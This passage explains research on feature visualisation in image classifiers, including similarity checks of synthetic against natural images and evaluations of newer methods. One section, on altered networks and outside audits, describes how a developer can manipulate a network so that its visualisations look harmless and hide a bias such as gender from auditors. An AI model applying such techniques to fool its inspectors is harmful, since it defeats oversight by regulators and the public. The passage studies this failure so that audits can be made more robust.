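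### Does a synthetic image take the usual route?

A synthetic image can also mislead by activating a unit through different earlier units than photographs do. *Don't trust your eyes* tested for this in an unaltered InceptionV1. Photographs of cats have paws, whiskers and fur in common, so they should activate many of the same units on the way to the "cat" output. A good synthetic image for "cat" should activate many of those units too.

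Geirhos and colleagues randomly chose ten classes, made ten synthetic images for each with the 2017 recipe, and compared these with photographs that the network had classified correctly. In each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. This correlation is 1 if the layer's neurons, ranked from weakest to strongest activation, are in the same order for both images, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They used a sample because comparing every pair of photographs across all 1,000 classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years.

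They then put the correlations on a common scale:

score = (s − s_different)/(s_same − s_different)

Here s is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class. The two baselines are the average correlations between photographs of the same class and between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that synthetic images are no more similar to those photographs than photographs of other classes are. For example, if the baselines are 0.5 and 0.3 and s is 0.32, the score is 0.1.

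The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. There, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for a photographed cat than the activations for a photographed pizza were. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

An unfamiliar subject is not enough to explain this effect. To test that explanation, Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object in these collections still resembled one another much more than synthetic images resembled real ones.

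They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The result is good evidence that networks process these synthetic images unusually, but a low score does not necessarily mean an image shows the wrong feature. The comparison uses individual neurons, each at a fixed position. If a synthetic image repeats a snout in every corner while photographs usually have one near the middle, the same channels may be active in different places, which would lower the score. Averaging each channel over all positions first would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

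An image that isolates what excites a unit should also lack the backgrounds that photographs of a class often share. The missing background would lower the score too, even though leaving it out is an advantage. Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthetic images may differ from photographs in simple features, but argue that good ones should match photographs in the layers that detect parts of objects.

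The normalised score is also unstable when the two baselines are nearly equal, because dividing by their difference turns a tiny change in correlation into a large change in score. The researchers left out the few layers in which the difference was below 0.01. They tested only the output units of one network, with one recipe, whereas most experiments on human prediction have used units inside the network.

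A high score also does not prove that an image explains a unit well. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass could pass the check while wrongly suggesting that the unit detects cows. Natural examples pass automatically because they are ordinary photographs, so the check cannot show whether they explain a unit better.

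### Newer methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on every new visualisation method. *Feature Accentuation* ran it on its own method, which exaggerates whatever in a photograph excites a unit. For output units, the altered photographs resembled real photographs of the target class even more than the real ones resembled one another, so the paper calls them "supernatural". Without the penalty that keeps activations close to those of the original photograph, the altered images' activations became more like those of ordinary synthetic images.

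This is a clear improvement, but some of the resemblance is built in, because the method starts with a photograph and penalises changes in its activations. The altered photograph can also match the target class well without its activations staying close to the original's. In that case, it is a less reliable explanation of why the network responded to the original.

*Feature Accentuation* also warns that accentuating an unrelated class can add features that were never there. "School bus" was one of the classes that a photograph of an iguana activated least, yet maximising that class produced an image that looked as if the network had seen something bus-like in the animal. The method therefore combines the accentuated image with a heat map that hides changes in areas that did not contribute to the original response.

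One experiment tested whether accentuated images help people understand why a unit responds strongly to photographs that differ from its top natural examples. Participants chose which of two similar photographs would activate the unit more. Their accuracy was 58.4% with accentuated images, 55.9% with natural examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The reported advantage over natural examples is statistically significant but small, and each average has a standard error of about five percentage points. The task also favoured accentuation, because it used photographs that the natural examples were unlikely to explain well.

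Görgün and colleagues report a related but narrower comparison for VITAL, in which they mapped the activations of photographs and synthetic images of five dog breeds in the layer before the output. VITAL's images landed in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while those made with the 2017 recipe collapsed to a single point far from any photograph. However, the comparison covers only one late layer, and in the path check the 2017 recipe does worst in earlier layers. VITAL also ignores position when it matches the activations in each channel, so it might not do well in a comparison that depends on position.

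Images can also be atypical because they activate their target too strongly. Bladon and Bent describe their optimised faces as "adversarial super-stimuli" rather than typical examples.

### Altered networks and outside audits

The path check concerned an unmodified network. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can change its synthetic images almost at will while keeping its behaviour on photographs nearly the same. They altered the images for the last layer of InceptionV1, for example to show features of unrelated classes, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the images for all 512 units in one layer almost identical without any loss of accuracy. Adversarial training did not prevent this. In a robust ResNet-50, a similar change lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%.

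Natural examples can also be manipulated. *Don't trust your eyes* cites work by Nanfack and colleagues (2024), who changed which photographs activate a unit most while leaving its synthetic images unchanged. Comparing the two types of image might expose a manipulation that affects only one, but someone could try to alter both.

This matters most when an outsider, such as a regulator, inspects a network that someone else has trained. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in their 2019 survey that feature visualisation should become part of testing AI applications. But a company may have a reason to hide, for example, that its network uses a person's gender to make decisions, because removing this bias might make the network less accurate. If an auditor looks for the bias only in synthetic images, the company could alter the network so that the images look harmless.

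Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable auditing tool for anyone who did not train the network. They do not know whether such deception will become realistic, and they note that most developers have good intentions. An auditor who knows about a particular manipulation can probably detect it, but the developer could then try another. Direct tests of the network's decisions are less vulnerable, because these manipulations leave its behaviour on real inputs largely unchanged. For example, an auditor can check whether gender affects the decisions by comparing them for people who differ in gender but are otherwise similar, without interpreting any unit.

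### Generating hypotheses and combining evidence

In a poster on their work, Geirhos and colleagues still recommend synthetic images for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar view of every method that looks for what activates part of a network. It treats the results as candidate explanations until researchers have thoroughly validated them. The researchers who studied the curve detectors worked this way.

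*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies feature visualisation to a network that classifies images of tissue. It advises readers to treat the pictures as specific to a model and dataset, not as faithful reconstructions of how the network makes decisions. A pathologist might notice an unexpected pattern in such a picture and then check whether it affects how the network classifies real samples.

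*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that synthetic images have done poorly in experiments partly because people used them alone, and recommends combining them with other methods. Geirhos and colleagues also advise always combining them with natural examples. But more examples of strong activation may add little, because two units can share their five or ten highest peaks and still respond very differently to inputs close to those peaks. In the occlusion experiment, mixing synthetic images with top natural examples did not help people.

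Evidence from the rest of the activation range should be more useful. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a way to collect it for features from a sparse autoencoder. Each set of evidence includes an image with a high activation, a heat map of where the feature is active, an image with a low activation, and two reconstructions, one with the feature weakened and the other with it strengthened. A model uses this evidence to write a one-sentence description of the feature, which is then tested by using it to predict which of two images activates the feature more. A description that fits the top image but not the changes in the reconstructions is probably wrong.

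*SPADE* (2023) simplifies the network before visualising it, removing connections that matter little for a particular image so that a unit's other roles are less likely to interfere. In a user study with known answers, people correctly identified which areas had influenced the output in 69.8% of cases with this method and 56.7% without it. The method applies to one image at a time, so it does not provide a general description of the unit.

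### Building networks that are easier to visualise

The theory also gives a reason to design networks whose units are guaranteed to behave in simple ways, since a unit's extremes would then reveal more about the rest of its responses. The limit on the slope is one such guarantee, and adversarial training tends to move networks towards it. However, guaranteeing accurate predictions requires very strict limits, and units simple enough to satisfy them might be unable to recognise much.

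Geirhos and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect in 84 units of InceptionV1, using existing data on how well people understood them. For each unit, they started a search from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. If a unit were a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient would not change direction. People tended to understand units better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search, with a correlation of −0.36.

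The effect weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with people's understanding (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear, then testing whether people understand their units better.
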